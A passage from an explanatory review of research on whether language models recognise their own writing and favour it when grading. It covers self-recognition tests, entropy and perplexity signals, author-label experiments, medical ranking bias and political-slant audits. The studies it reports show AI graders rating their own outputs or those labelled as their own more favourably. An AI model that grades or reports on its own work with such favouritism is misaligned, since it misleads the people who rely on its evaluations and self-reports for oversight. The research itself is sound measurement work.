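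St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to differences in test design. They gave 21 models from 2024 and 2025 both pairs and single texts, and scored the single texts by balanced accuracy. As a rough measure of quality, they used each model's rating on Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. They fitted

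accuracy = α + β × (model's own rating − other author's rating)

For pairs, a typical model would score 60% against a model with the same rating (average α = 0.60), 75% against one rated 100 points lower, and 45% against one rated 100 points higher (β = 0.15 per 100 points). For single texts, the corresponding scores would be 54%, 60% and 48% (α = 0.54, β = 0.06).

α is the expected accuracy against an equally rated model, so an α above 0.5 suggests some recognition beyond a preference for quality. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.72 for pairs and 0.62 for single texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.75 for pairs but only 0.51 for single texts, so it apparently needed a second text for comparison. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length, so differences in length could account for part of these figures.

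They also presented the texts as the model's own earlier replies. For single texts, this brought α within 0.05 of chance for all twelve models in the analysis. Khullar and colleagues found that models often rate a text more favourably when it is presented this way. Presenting a text as the model's own reply can therefore change how the model grades it without helping the model identify its author.

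### Ten models and two thousand texts

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, October 2025) reports a larger test of single texts. The ten models tested were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3, GLM-4.5, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length.

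| Measure | 100-word texts | 500-word texts | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, yes or no | 82.1% | 72.3% | 90% for always answering "no" |
| Range over the ten models, yes or no | 47.9–90.0% | 11.4–90.0% | |
| Accuracy in naming the author | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10% for guessing |
| Guesses that named a GPT or Claude model | 94.0% | 97.7% | 40% of texts were by these models |

The yes-or-no answers were less accurate for longer texts, even though longer texts contain more evidence of style. The lowest score, 11.4%, is close to the 10% a model would get by claiming every text as its own. The model with that score must have claimed at least 87% of the texts it didn't write, because even if it had recognised none of its own, it could have correctly rejected at most 0.114/0.9 = 12.7% of the others.

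A model can score below 90% and still be able to recognise its own text. For example, a model that claimed 90% of its own texts and 20% of the others would have an accuracy of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 81%, but a balanced accuracy of 85%. The F1 scores are better evidence. This hypothetical model would have an F1 of 49%, and a model that claimed every text would have an F1 of 18%. None of the ten real models reached 30%, so some may have had a weak ability to recognise their own text, but none had a good one.

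The models failed in different ways. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed to have written a text, while GLM claimed to have written nearly half of them. When GPT-5 wrote out its reasoning, it leaned towards "no" to avoid claiming authorship without certainty. Such an answer reflects a policy about making claims and would be the same whether or not the model recognised the text.

On the naming task, only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author. Telling them beforehand that one of the ten had written each text made little difference. When Bai and colleagues asked each model who it was, all of them always gave the right family except GLM, which called itself Claude half the time. The models made more mistakes with exact names, and GPT-5 sometimes answered that "gpt-5" didn't exist yet.

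The models' reasoning suggests that they matched good writing to famous names. In one case, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because of the pattern "not merely X but Y". But the text was written by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found similar failures in models that judged code. They gave three sets of programming problems to DeepSeek V3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Balanced accuracy on single solutions was between 49% and 58%, and GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 trials.

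Their best result was for Grok, which labelled as its own 89% of the solutions it had written to one set of problems and 72% of other models' solutions. Such weak recognition would be of little use for correcting a report of slant. The model that rates its own articles two points too far to the right could subtract two points from its rating of every article it labels as its own. If it recognised articles as well as Grok recognised code, and half the articles were its own, this would reduce its average error from 1.0 to 0.83. If only one article in ten were its own, the average error would rise from 0.2 to 1.3, because the model would adjust so many ratings that were already correct.

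When models had to pick their own solution from a pair, their accuracy depended largely on whose code was longer. Claude Haiku scored 83.9% against DeepSeek, whose code was usually shorter, but 31.5% against GPT-5, whose code was usually longer. Across 14 such combinations, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer.

Knowing something about a model family could make a model's guesses about authorship worse. Barkhordar and Thapa told GPT-5.3-Codex that Claude Opus 4.6 had written one of two solutions and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the other. It identified Claude's solution 7.8% of the time. It tended to credit Claude with the solution that contained an explanatory note. That rule would have worked well for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 almost never wrote such notes. A model that reviews its own articles could make the same mistake if it based its idea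 of how it writes on an earlier or smaller model in its family.

After the researchers removed notes and comments from the code and gave variables neutral names, GPT-5 recognised its own code against Grok's only 45.2% of the time. A simple classifier trained on examples from both models got 93.9% of the pairs right, so the code still contained enough information to identify which model wrote it.

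### Reacting to one's own text without naming it

Models also respond to their own text in ways that asking them about authorship doesn't reveal. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain a model was about each next token (its entropy) as it read answers by itself and by others. Five models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, all well behind the best current ones, answered the same 20 prompts. Each had lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model's answers had simply been easier to predict, all five models would have had low entropy on them, not just the one that wrote them.

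The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. At about 70 billion parameters, entropy was lower by 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token. The effect also depended on post-training. OLMo 3 32B didn't show it after pretraining alone. After training on example answers, the model showed it only for text placed in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text placed elsewhere, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers strengthened it further.

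G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprise. Let H be the entropy before a token arrives and S the surprise of that token, which is −log p for a token to which the model gave probability p. The entropy then changes by ΔH, where approximately

ΔH/H = a(S − H)/H + β

The sensitivity a was similar in all their conditions, but β was strongly negative only when the text was formatted as a chat. In an invented example with a = 0.1, β = −0.05 and H = 1, a token exactly as surprising as expected (S = 1) lowers the entropy by 5%, while one with S = 3 raises it by 15%. Another model's answer tends to contain more tokens with high surprise for the model reading it, so that model's entropy stays higher. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the pattern for high surprise, its entropy rose, so the link between surprise and entropy is causal.

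A model can react in this way without representing the text as its own. To answer "yes" when asked whether it wrote the text, it would also have to detect that the text is unsurprising and attribute that to having written it, even though a famous quotation or a text on a simple subject can be just as unsurprising. Llama 3 8B did not appear to do this in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments. Its own texts had lower perplexity than human ones, but the correlation between its answers about authorship and perplexity was at most 0.16.

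The inference is even harder without the original prompt. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) tested whether perplexity alone could separate models' own news summaries from human ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own summary had lower perplexity than the human one in 99% of random pairings when the model was also given the original prompt, but in 48% when it was given only the summary. An auditor who pastes an article into a new conversation without the original request may therefore remove most of this evidence.

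A simple classifier using the model's activations reached 99% on the same measure without the prompt, so the activations still contained information that perplexity did not capture. But Ardoin and colleagues compared the model's text only with human text in this test, so the classifier may have learned to detect machine-written text in general.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, also included texts by other models. They showed three models with about 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Average accuracies were between 39% and 49%. They then used a classifier to predict from the model's activations who wrote each text, and edited the activations so that the model gave the matching answer. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%. This improvement is evidence that the activations distinguish the texts, but the models had not learned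 to report the distinction themselves, because the classifier determined their answers.

### Comparing a reply with what the model meant to write

Llama 3.1 70B could explicitly report whether someone else had written the beginning of its reply. G. and Lindsey asked it to think of a food and explain why it found that food interesting. In some trials, they inserted the words "Haggis is" at the start of its answer. After finishing the answer, the model had to report whether anyone had inserted the opening. On food and four other subjects where the model reliably detected short insertions, it gave a probability of 56 to 99% that someone had.

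The researchers then replaced the model's stored activations for the question with those from a prompt that asked about haggis. The reported probability fell below 1% for four of the subjects and to 16% for the fifth. The replacement could change the verdict even when made after the model had finished answering. The model evidently compared the answer with a stored intention, and only when it had to report.

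This comparison did not use the signals of surprise and entropy. When G. and Lindsey transferred only the part of the change that lay along the internal directions for those signals, the verdict stayed the same. Transferring the rest reproduced the full effect. So the same model can react to its own text through one mechanism and report an insertion through another, and a model that does the first well may not do the second well.

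*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested something similar by injecting concepts. It suggests that checking text against earlier intentions might explain self-recognition more generally. This could help a model recognise an article in the conversation where it wrote it, but in a new conversation the model has no stored intention to compare the article with.

Even so, models can sometimes find changes another model has made to their text. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model edit part of another's story, then asked the model that wrote the story to find the edited part. Six frontier models did better than chance over 36,000 stories, though their accuracy varied greatly with which model had done the editing. A model could succeed by noticing a change of style in the middle of the story, without knowing which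 of the two styles was its own.

### The default assistant as the standard

When a model claims a text as its own, it may be recognising the character in whose voice the text is written more than the model that wrote it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., June 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then judged, in its usual assistant persona, whether it had written each summary. It claimed the librarian's summaries with an average probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05, although it had written both. It also claimed summaries by the pretrained version of Llama about as confidently as its own.

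For each character p, G. calculated how much more uncertain the model was when it read that character's summaries as the assistant than when it read them as the character:

gap = H(assistant reading p's text) − H(p reading p's text)

The larger the gap, the less often the assistant identified the text as its own (r = −0.81). The model had very low entropy on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence but still did not identify them as its own, so low entropy alone was not enough for it to claim a text.

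The assistant also mattered when the model judged texts as another character. For the characters least like the assistant, the best predictor of whether the model claimed to have written a text was the assistant's entropy on the text minus the character's own. As the pirate, for example, the model tended to claim texts that were easier to predict as the pirate than as the assistant, whoever had written them. When G. replaced the assistant with other characters in this formula, few worked as well. G. speculates that the model implicitly tests whether the current character or the assistant is the more likely author. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, with 30 summaries per character.

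If this holds for longer texts, a model may deny writing a socialist article that it wrote at a user's request, and say it wrote a bland one that came from another assistant. An auditor who wants the model to use its self-knowledge would do better to tell it which texts are its own. But this could also make the model judge those texts more leniently. St. Amand and colleagues found that training models to recognise their own text generally made them prefer it too.

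## Whether models favour their own text when grading

When a model grades a mixed set of texts, it often scores its own highest. It may be favouring them, or it may have written the best ones. To tell the difference, one has to compare the model's scores with other graders' scores for the same texts. Let sⱼ(x) be the score that grader j gives text x, and s̄(x) the average score from independent graders. Then

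self-preference = mean(sⱼ − s̄) for j's own texts − mean(sⱼ − s̄) for other writers' texts

The first term compares scores for identical texts, so their quality cancels out. The second term measures how lenient the grader is in general. The difference between the two terms has the same form as D, the quantity the slant test proposed earlier would measure.

Suppose models K and L each write 100 essays on the same topics, and K grades every essay out of 10.

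| Essays | K's average score | Independent graders' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by K | 8.6 | 7.6 | +1.0 |
| Written by L | 7.1 | 6.1 | +1.0 |

K scores its own essay higher than L's on 90 of the 100 topics, but this is not evidence of favouritism, because the independent graders also put K's essays 1.5 points ahead. K scores both models' essays 1.0 point higher than those graders do, so its self-preference is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. A weak model can have a high self-preference even though it nearly always ranks its own essays last. If model M gives its own essays 6.0 where independent graders give them 4.5, and scores everyone else's correctly, its self-preference is +1.5.

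### Recognition and familiarity as causes

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B wrote news summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, and judged which was better and, separately, which it had written. For every pair of models, the probabilities that each would prefer its own summary to the other's added up to more than 1. They would have added up to 1 (0.6 and 0.4, for example) if both models had applied the same standard, so at least some favouritism was present.

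The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both exceeded 90% accuracy. The models' preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them.

Panickssery and colleagues accept that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Fine-tuning also made the models much more confident in their choices between summaries, and greater confidence can move a model's scores for both recognition and preference away from 50%. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or number of vowels of two summaries, showed the same relationship between the two scores. The researchers concluded that the training procedure had probably not distorted the result, but it could also mean that something other than recognition affects both scores. Before fine-tuning,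 Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the summaries swapped places, so few of its preferences were independent of order.

Current models are poor at identifying which texts they wrote, so self-recognition can explain their favouritism only if they respond to authorship without being able to report it. A simpler explanation is familiarity, since a grader may prefer text with low perplexity, which its own text usually has.

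Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on conversations in which users had voted between two models' answers. They measured bias as

bias = P(grader chooses its own answer | users preferred it) − P(grader chooses the other answer | users preferred that one)

GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. The difference, 0.520, was the highest bias score of the eight models, all from 2023 or earlier. Three others had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

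However, an impartial grader can also score high on this measure. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, that users vote for the worse answer 10% of the time, and that the grader is always right. Users then vote for the other answer in 18 pairs, but the grader agrees with them in only 9, because the other 9 votes are wrong. They vote for GPT-4's answer in 82 pairs, and the grader agrees in 81. The measured bias is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, even though the grader has no favouritism. Users did prefer GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs in the study, so this effect could account for some of the 0.520.

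The evidence on perplexity is separate from that measure. When choosing between two answers, four of the six models whose perplexity Wataoka and colleagues could calculate depended on perplexity more strongly than users did. For most of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the grader had written one of the answers, which suggests that familiarity matters rather than authorship. In later tests, perplexity also influenced Llama 2 and Llama 3 models more than it influenced people. But Wataoka and colleagues had no perplexity figures for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

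Perplexity also leaves most of a grader's choices unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined graders comparing answers in different languages. The correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9 to 16% of the variation in preference. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the grader still tended to favour English over Chinese.

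### How much of the effect is really about quality

A grader is most likely to misjudge answers to questions that it can't answer itself, and those are the questions on which its own answers are wrong. When it votes for its own wrong answer, it may simply be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore checked whether graders vote for other models' bad answers just as often. Let s(A, B) be the probability that the grader votes for answer A over answer B. For each question where its own answer was inferior to a reference answer, they calculated

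excess = s(own inferior answer, reference) − s(another model's inferior answer, reference)

Only the first term includes the grader's own text, but guessing on hard questions should affect both terms equally. The researchers applied this correction to four earlier studies, with 16 models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. On average, it removed 89.6% of the self-preference the original methods measured. In 44% of the experiments, the grader showed no remaining bias or favoured the other model's answer.

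That average hides a difference between weak and strong models. These are the results for Qwen2.5 models on open-ended requests, where three other models had decided which answers were inferior:

| Parameters | Votes for own inferior answer | Excess over votes for other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
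| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

In the raw votes, the smallest model appears the most biased and the largest the least, but the correction nearly reverses this order. The smallest model voted almost at random regardless of who wrote the answer, while about half of the largest model's votes for its own inferior answers were specific to its own work. The correction therefore gives little reason to dismiss favouritism in models much stronger than these.

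Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to control for quality. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, answered 596 prompts and then graded all the answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. Trained annotators rated the same answers. The researchers fitted an equation that, leaving out a term for the quality being graded, is

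grader's score = a + b × human score + γ × (1 if own text) + λ × (1 if by another model in the family)

Subtracting average leniency, as in the invented example, assumes that a grader is equally lenient to good and bad texts. Here b can differ between graders, so a grader that gives every text a similar score isn't mistaken for one that marks down the best writer. The self-preference is γ. In the paper's illustration, b is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so for a text that people score at 0.5, the grader gives 0.65 if it wrote the text and 0.40 if it didn't.

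GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. But the human ratings were rather noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. If GPT-4o's answers were better than these ratings showed, part of that advantage would be counted in γ as self-preference.

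In some tests, models commonly mark their own answers down. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models, and treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. They then counted how often each model chose its own answer over an equally good one, whichever came first, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both were by other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest positive bias (74.1% − 43.4% = 30.7 points), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest negative bias (19.3% − 42.2% = −22.9 points).

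"Equally good" here means that GPT-5 and Gemini rated the answers equally good. If those two overrate Claude's answers, Claude will seem to mark itself down when it disagrees with them. Groupings by three human experts matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs that the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

Tests with right answers avoid arguments over taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models check whether texts met requirements such as containing no commas, and whether programs would pass particular tests. A computer could verify every verdict. For each grader, they calculated

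ratio = (share of its own failures that it marked as passes) / (the same share for unrelated models' failures)

On the programming tests, the ratio was significantly above 1 for most graders and reached 20 for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio could be this high because it rarely passed other models' failures. For example, if it wrongly passed 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own, the ratio would be 20. On the simpler text requirements, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and only two differed significantly from 1.

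Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for difficulty. But even a clear standard can't show whether a model favours its own text or just misses its own errors. If GPT-5 misreads what a program is supposed to do, it will write the wrong program and then, for the same reason, predict that the program will pass.

### A test on medical questions

The most recent large test used much stronger models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that American physicians had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The main measure was

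rank bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model that wrote the answer

A rank of 1 is best, so a positive number means a model placed its own answer higher than the other graders did. General leniency can't affect this measure, because every grader must use each rank from 1 to 8 once. The average ranks in the table follow from the published win rates and overall mean ranks. Scores range from 0 to 5, and the score difference is the grader's score for its own answers minus the other graders' scores for them.

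| Grader | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank the others gave them | Rank bias | Score difference | Comparisons its own answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
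| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by an average of 1.22 places. Win rates would be a misleading measure of this bias because they also depend on how good the answers are. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer 99.4% of the time, but the other graders also judged its answers the best. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own only 30.2% of the time, yet still ranked it higher than the others did. Score differences are misleading too, because they aren't corrected for how leniently each model grades. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other graders did but usually ranked them first, so it must have scored its competitors' answers even lower.

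The other models ranked Opus's answers at 2.0 on average, so Opus could not have shown a rank bias much above 1.0, and it came close to that. Its bias may therefore be stronger than its place in the table suggests. The Qwen models' bias may be weaker than their place suggests, because a grader that ranks erratically will place every poor answer closer to the middle, including its own. This could explain a shift from 7.0 to 6.7. Erratic ranking can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other models already ranked Sol's answers near the middle and Sol ranked them almost at the top.

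The favouritism persisted in several other checks. Correcting for the order of the answers left the average unchanged. When graders ranked 100 of the questions without written criteria, the average was 1.26 places. The favouritism appeared in every medical specialty. In 200 simulated consultations, where models ranked whole conversations with a patient, the average was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation they saw. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations were the best of the eight after two turns and the worst after eight turns. The share of comparisons they won in its own rankings fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its rank bias stayed positive throughout.

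These checks can't rule out that each model has its own standard for a good medical answer and applies it equally to all answers. If Sol's standard favours answers that begin with contraindications, Sol will write its own answers that way and rank them highly, but it would also rank other answers highly if they began that way. Human reviewers could decide whether Sol's standard is a good one, but Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review.

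Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, also found favouritism, using a German benchmark in which physicians had judged every answer. Four of five small or mid-sized models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, rated their own answers more favourably than graders from other model families did. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with physicians nearly as well as individual physicians agreed with their colleagues (kappas of 0.694 and 0.709). It had written none of the answers, so this figure doesn't show how well a model would grade its own.

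### Changing only the stated author

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues tested whether a model's grading depends on who it is told wrote a text. They kept the two summaries the same and labelled them with their sources, either correctly or swapped. On one of their two sets of news articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for these models on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

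A summary still carries its writer's style, so a grader may notice that a label is false. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used material with no style to recognise. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times. All ten then graded the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

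Without labels, the raw scores suggested strong biases in both directions. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others', and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points below. Most graders scored Kimi's selections highly, however, so the high scores it gave them were largely deserved. After correction for the quality of the selections and the severity of the graders, the average self-preference was 0.003 points without two graders that gave almost everything the same score. It was 0.18 with them, but a version of the analysis that let each grader have its own bias found no significant average self-preference. That version did find large differences between graders, so some may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

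Chae and colleagues treat this result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model's selections followed a recognisable pattern that should have been familiar to it. The test is weak because the models chose the sentences but didn't write them, so there is no reason to expect the wording to be especially predictable for the model that selected it. The result fits equally well with the view that favouritism in other studies comes from style.

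The researchers then paired selections that a grader had scored about equally and labelled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". These are the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the grader's own work than when labelled as another model's, and the true source made no difference. All ten graders favoured selections labelled as their own. Six raised the score for work labelled as their own and lowered it for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

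When the same ten models graded research proposals from 1 to 10, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Khullar and colleagues found that the stated author of a piece of code made little difference to how models from 2024 and 2025 rated it. When they varied the stated author, a model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Half a point is 5% of that range, which is close to the shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, or 7% of the range. They were comparing these small shifts with the much larger ones that occurred when the text appeared as the model's own earlier turn.

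Their tests on moral questions are more relevant to slant. Models wrote short stories in response to dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, then rated how harmful the stories were. Presenting a story as the model's own earlier turn tended to lower its harm rating most when the model really had written it. False attribution apparently has less effect, perhaps because the text doesn't resemble what the grader would write.

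Results varied widely for essays that the grader had not written. Khullar and colleagues describe shifts in the model's own favour as more common, but the average shift went the other way for seven of the ten models. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the essays 0.74 points more leniently, on a scale from 0 to 10, when they appeared to be its own, while Gemma 3 27B rated them 2.42 points more harshly.

### Labels on political text

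In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked models for something closer to a judgement of slant. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral wrote statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, the war in Ukraine and the structure of health care. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, as a percentage, under ten conditions. The prompt gave no source in one condition, and in the other nine it attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, or a language model, sometimes the grader itself.

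When the statements were shown without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of grader and writer. Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own statements than with those of the other models. When told that they had written a statement, three of the four models agreed with it less, whether or not they had written it, while o3-mini agreed a little more.

Individual cases suggest why. Grok 2 wrote two similar statements supporting Taiwan's independence. DeepSeek gave them 50% agreement when it didn't know the source, but 0% when told that it had written them itself, explaining that they contradicted the One-China policy. It gave another statement for Taiwanese sovereignty 85% when told the author was "a person" and 0% when told the author was "a person from China". Similarly, Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal public health care 95% when told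 the author was "a person" and 0% when told the author was "a person from the USA".

Germani and Spitale suggest that a model expects authors to share their government's position and penalises statements that don't fit. In these cases, the score seems to reflect whether the author would be expected to hold the view, rather than the view itself. Applied to the model itself, that would explain why a label saying "you wrote this" can lower a score. DeepSeek rejected a position that didn't fit the one it attributed to itself. Such large swings were exceptional, though. Over the whole set, attributing a statement to a person from China lowered DeepSeek's agreement by about 6 percentage points, the largest such drop of any of the four models. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by about 24 points.

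### Why revealing the writers' names had little effect on medical rankings

Ansari and colleagues tested whether labels push models to favour their own work by printing the writer's name beside every answer to 200 of their medical questions. The average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, whereas it should have risen if labels increased favouritism. The overall reduction was statistically significant, but Claude Opus 5 was the only individual grader to show a significant reduction.

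One possible reason is that a name, unlike the words "your own", identifies an answer as the grader's only if the grader knows that it is, say, GPT-5.6 Terra, and models often get their exact version wrong. Names also carry reputations. If all eight graders expect Claude Opus 5 to write the best answers, seeing the names will make their rankings more alike. Rank bias measures disagreement between a model and the other graders, so it would fall even if no grader became fairer. A visible name might also remind a grader of its conflict of interest and lead it to compensate. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but adding a condition that marks one answer as "yours" and leaves the others unnamed could.

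The two studies also used different material. Chae and colleagues removed style and matched the selections for quality, so almost nothing but the label could affect the score. The medical answers differed in style, content and quality, and the graders already favoured their own by more than a place before they saw any names. The two studies are compatible if a grader can favour a text both because it suits the grader's own habits and standards and because the grader is told the text is its own. Hiding the author removes only the second cause, which mattered less on the medical questions.

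### From quality to slant

All of these studies except the one on political statements measured the quality or harmfulness of a text. The programs that GPT-5 graded either passed a test or didn't, so its grading errors were easy to identify. There is rarely such a test for slant. A model whose values shaped both a text and its idea of balance can rate that text as more balanced than it is, even when it reports its own judgment accurately.

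Suppose independent graders place the political centre at 0 on the scale from −10 to +10, and model N places it at −2. The graders and N each score a text's balance as 10 minus the text's distance from where they place the centre.

| Text | Position | N's balance score | Independent graders' score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N's own | −2 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Another writer's, leaning the same way | −2 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
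| Another writer's, leaning the other way | +2 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

N's grades don't depend on who wrote a text. But its self-preference is 2 − 0 = +2 if its own text is compared with both of the other writers' texts, +4 if it is compared with only the text that leans the other way, and 0 if it is compared with only the one that leans the same way. The formula separates favouritism from agreement only when the other texts match the model's own in slant. Roytburg and colleagues did a similar kind of matching, by quality, when they compared a grader's inferior answers with other models' inferior answers.

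Even without favouritism, N still rates as balanced a text that the independent graders place at −2. Whether a model is partial to its own work or to its own opinions makes no difference to someone who wants to know if the text leans, but it matters to someone trying to correct the error. Having another model grade the text would remove the partiality to its own work, but it would correct for the model's opinions only if the other model places the centre somewhere else.

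The two errors should also affect reports of slant differently. A model that favours its own texts would understate their leans in both directions but report other writers' leans correctly, while a model with a misplaced centre would shift its reports on everyone's texts. Fitting separate lines to the model's own texts and to other writers' texts would therefore help to tell the two errors apart. This works only if the model's own texts lean both ways, because if they all leaned left by similar amounts, understated leans would look the same as shifted ones.

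Some criteria seem more open to favouritism than others. In their test of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy, and more on criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe a merit. Questions about slant tend to be more open to favouritism because they are about faults, such as using loaded words or leaving out one side's arguments.

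Author labels are harder to avoid with self-reports than with grading. A researcher can hide the author's name from a grader, but a user who asks a chatbot "was your answer biased?" has named the author, and the conversation already shows the text as the model's own turn. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends asking for an evaluation twice, once with the source and once without. For a self-report, a user can do this by pasting the text into a new conversation with no author and comparing the two evaluations. If they differ, the label or the setting has influenced at least one of them.

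Using several graders from different companies helps with favouritism more than with shared opinions. On text requirements that a computer could check, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. But the four models in Germani and Spitale's study came from four companies in three countries, and without labels they agreed with more than 90% of what the others wrote about contested topics. The statements may have been bland enough for almost anyone to accept, but if they leaned, a panel of these four models would probably not have detected it.

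## Audits in which a developer's model grades its own family

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used their own models to score their models' finished answers for political slant, rather than simply asking a model whether it was biased. This is still a form of self-report when the grader belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the answers.

### OpenAI's five axes

In October 2025, OpenAI published test results for GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking, with GPT-5 thinking as the grader. The test had about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal questions through neutral ones to emotionally charged conservative ones. On immigration, for example, the neutral question was about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one began with the claim that the country was being invaded.

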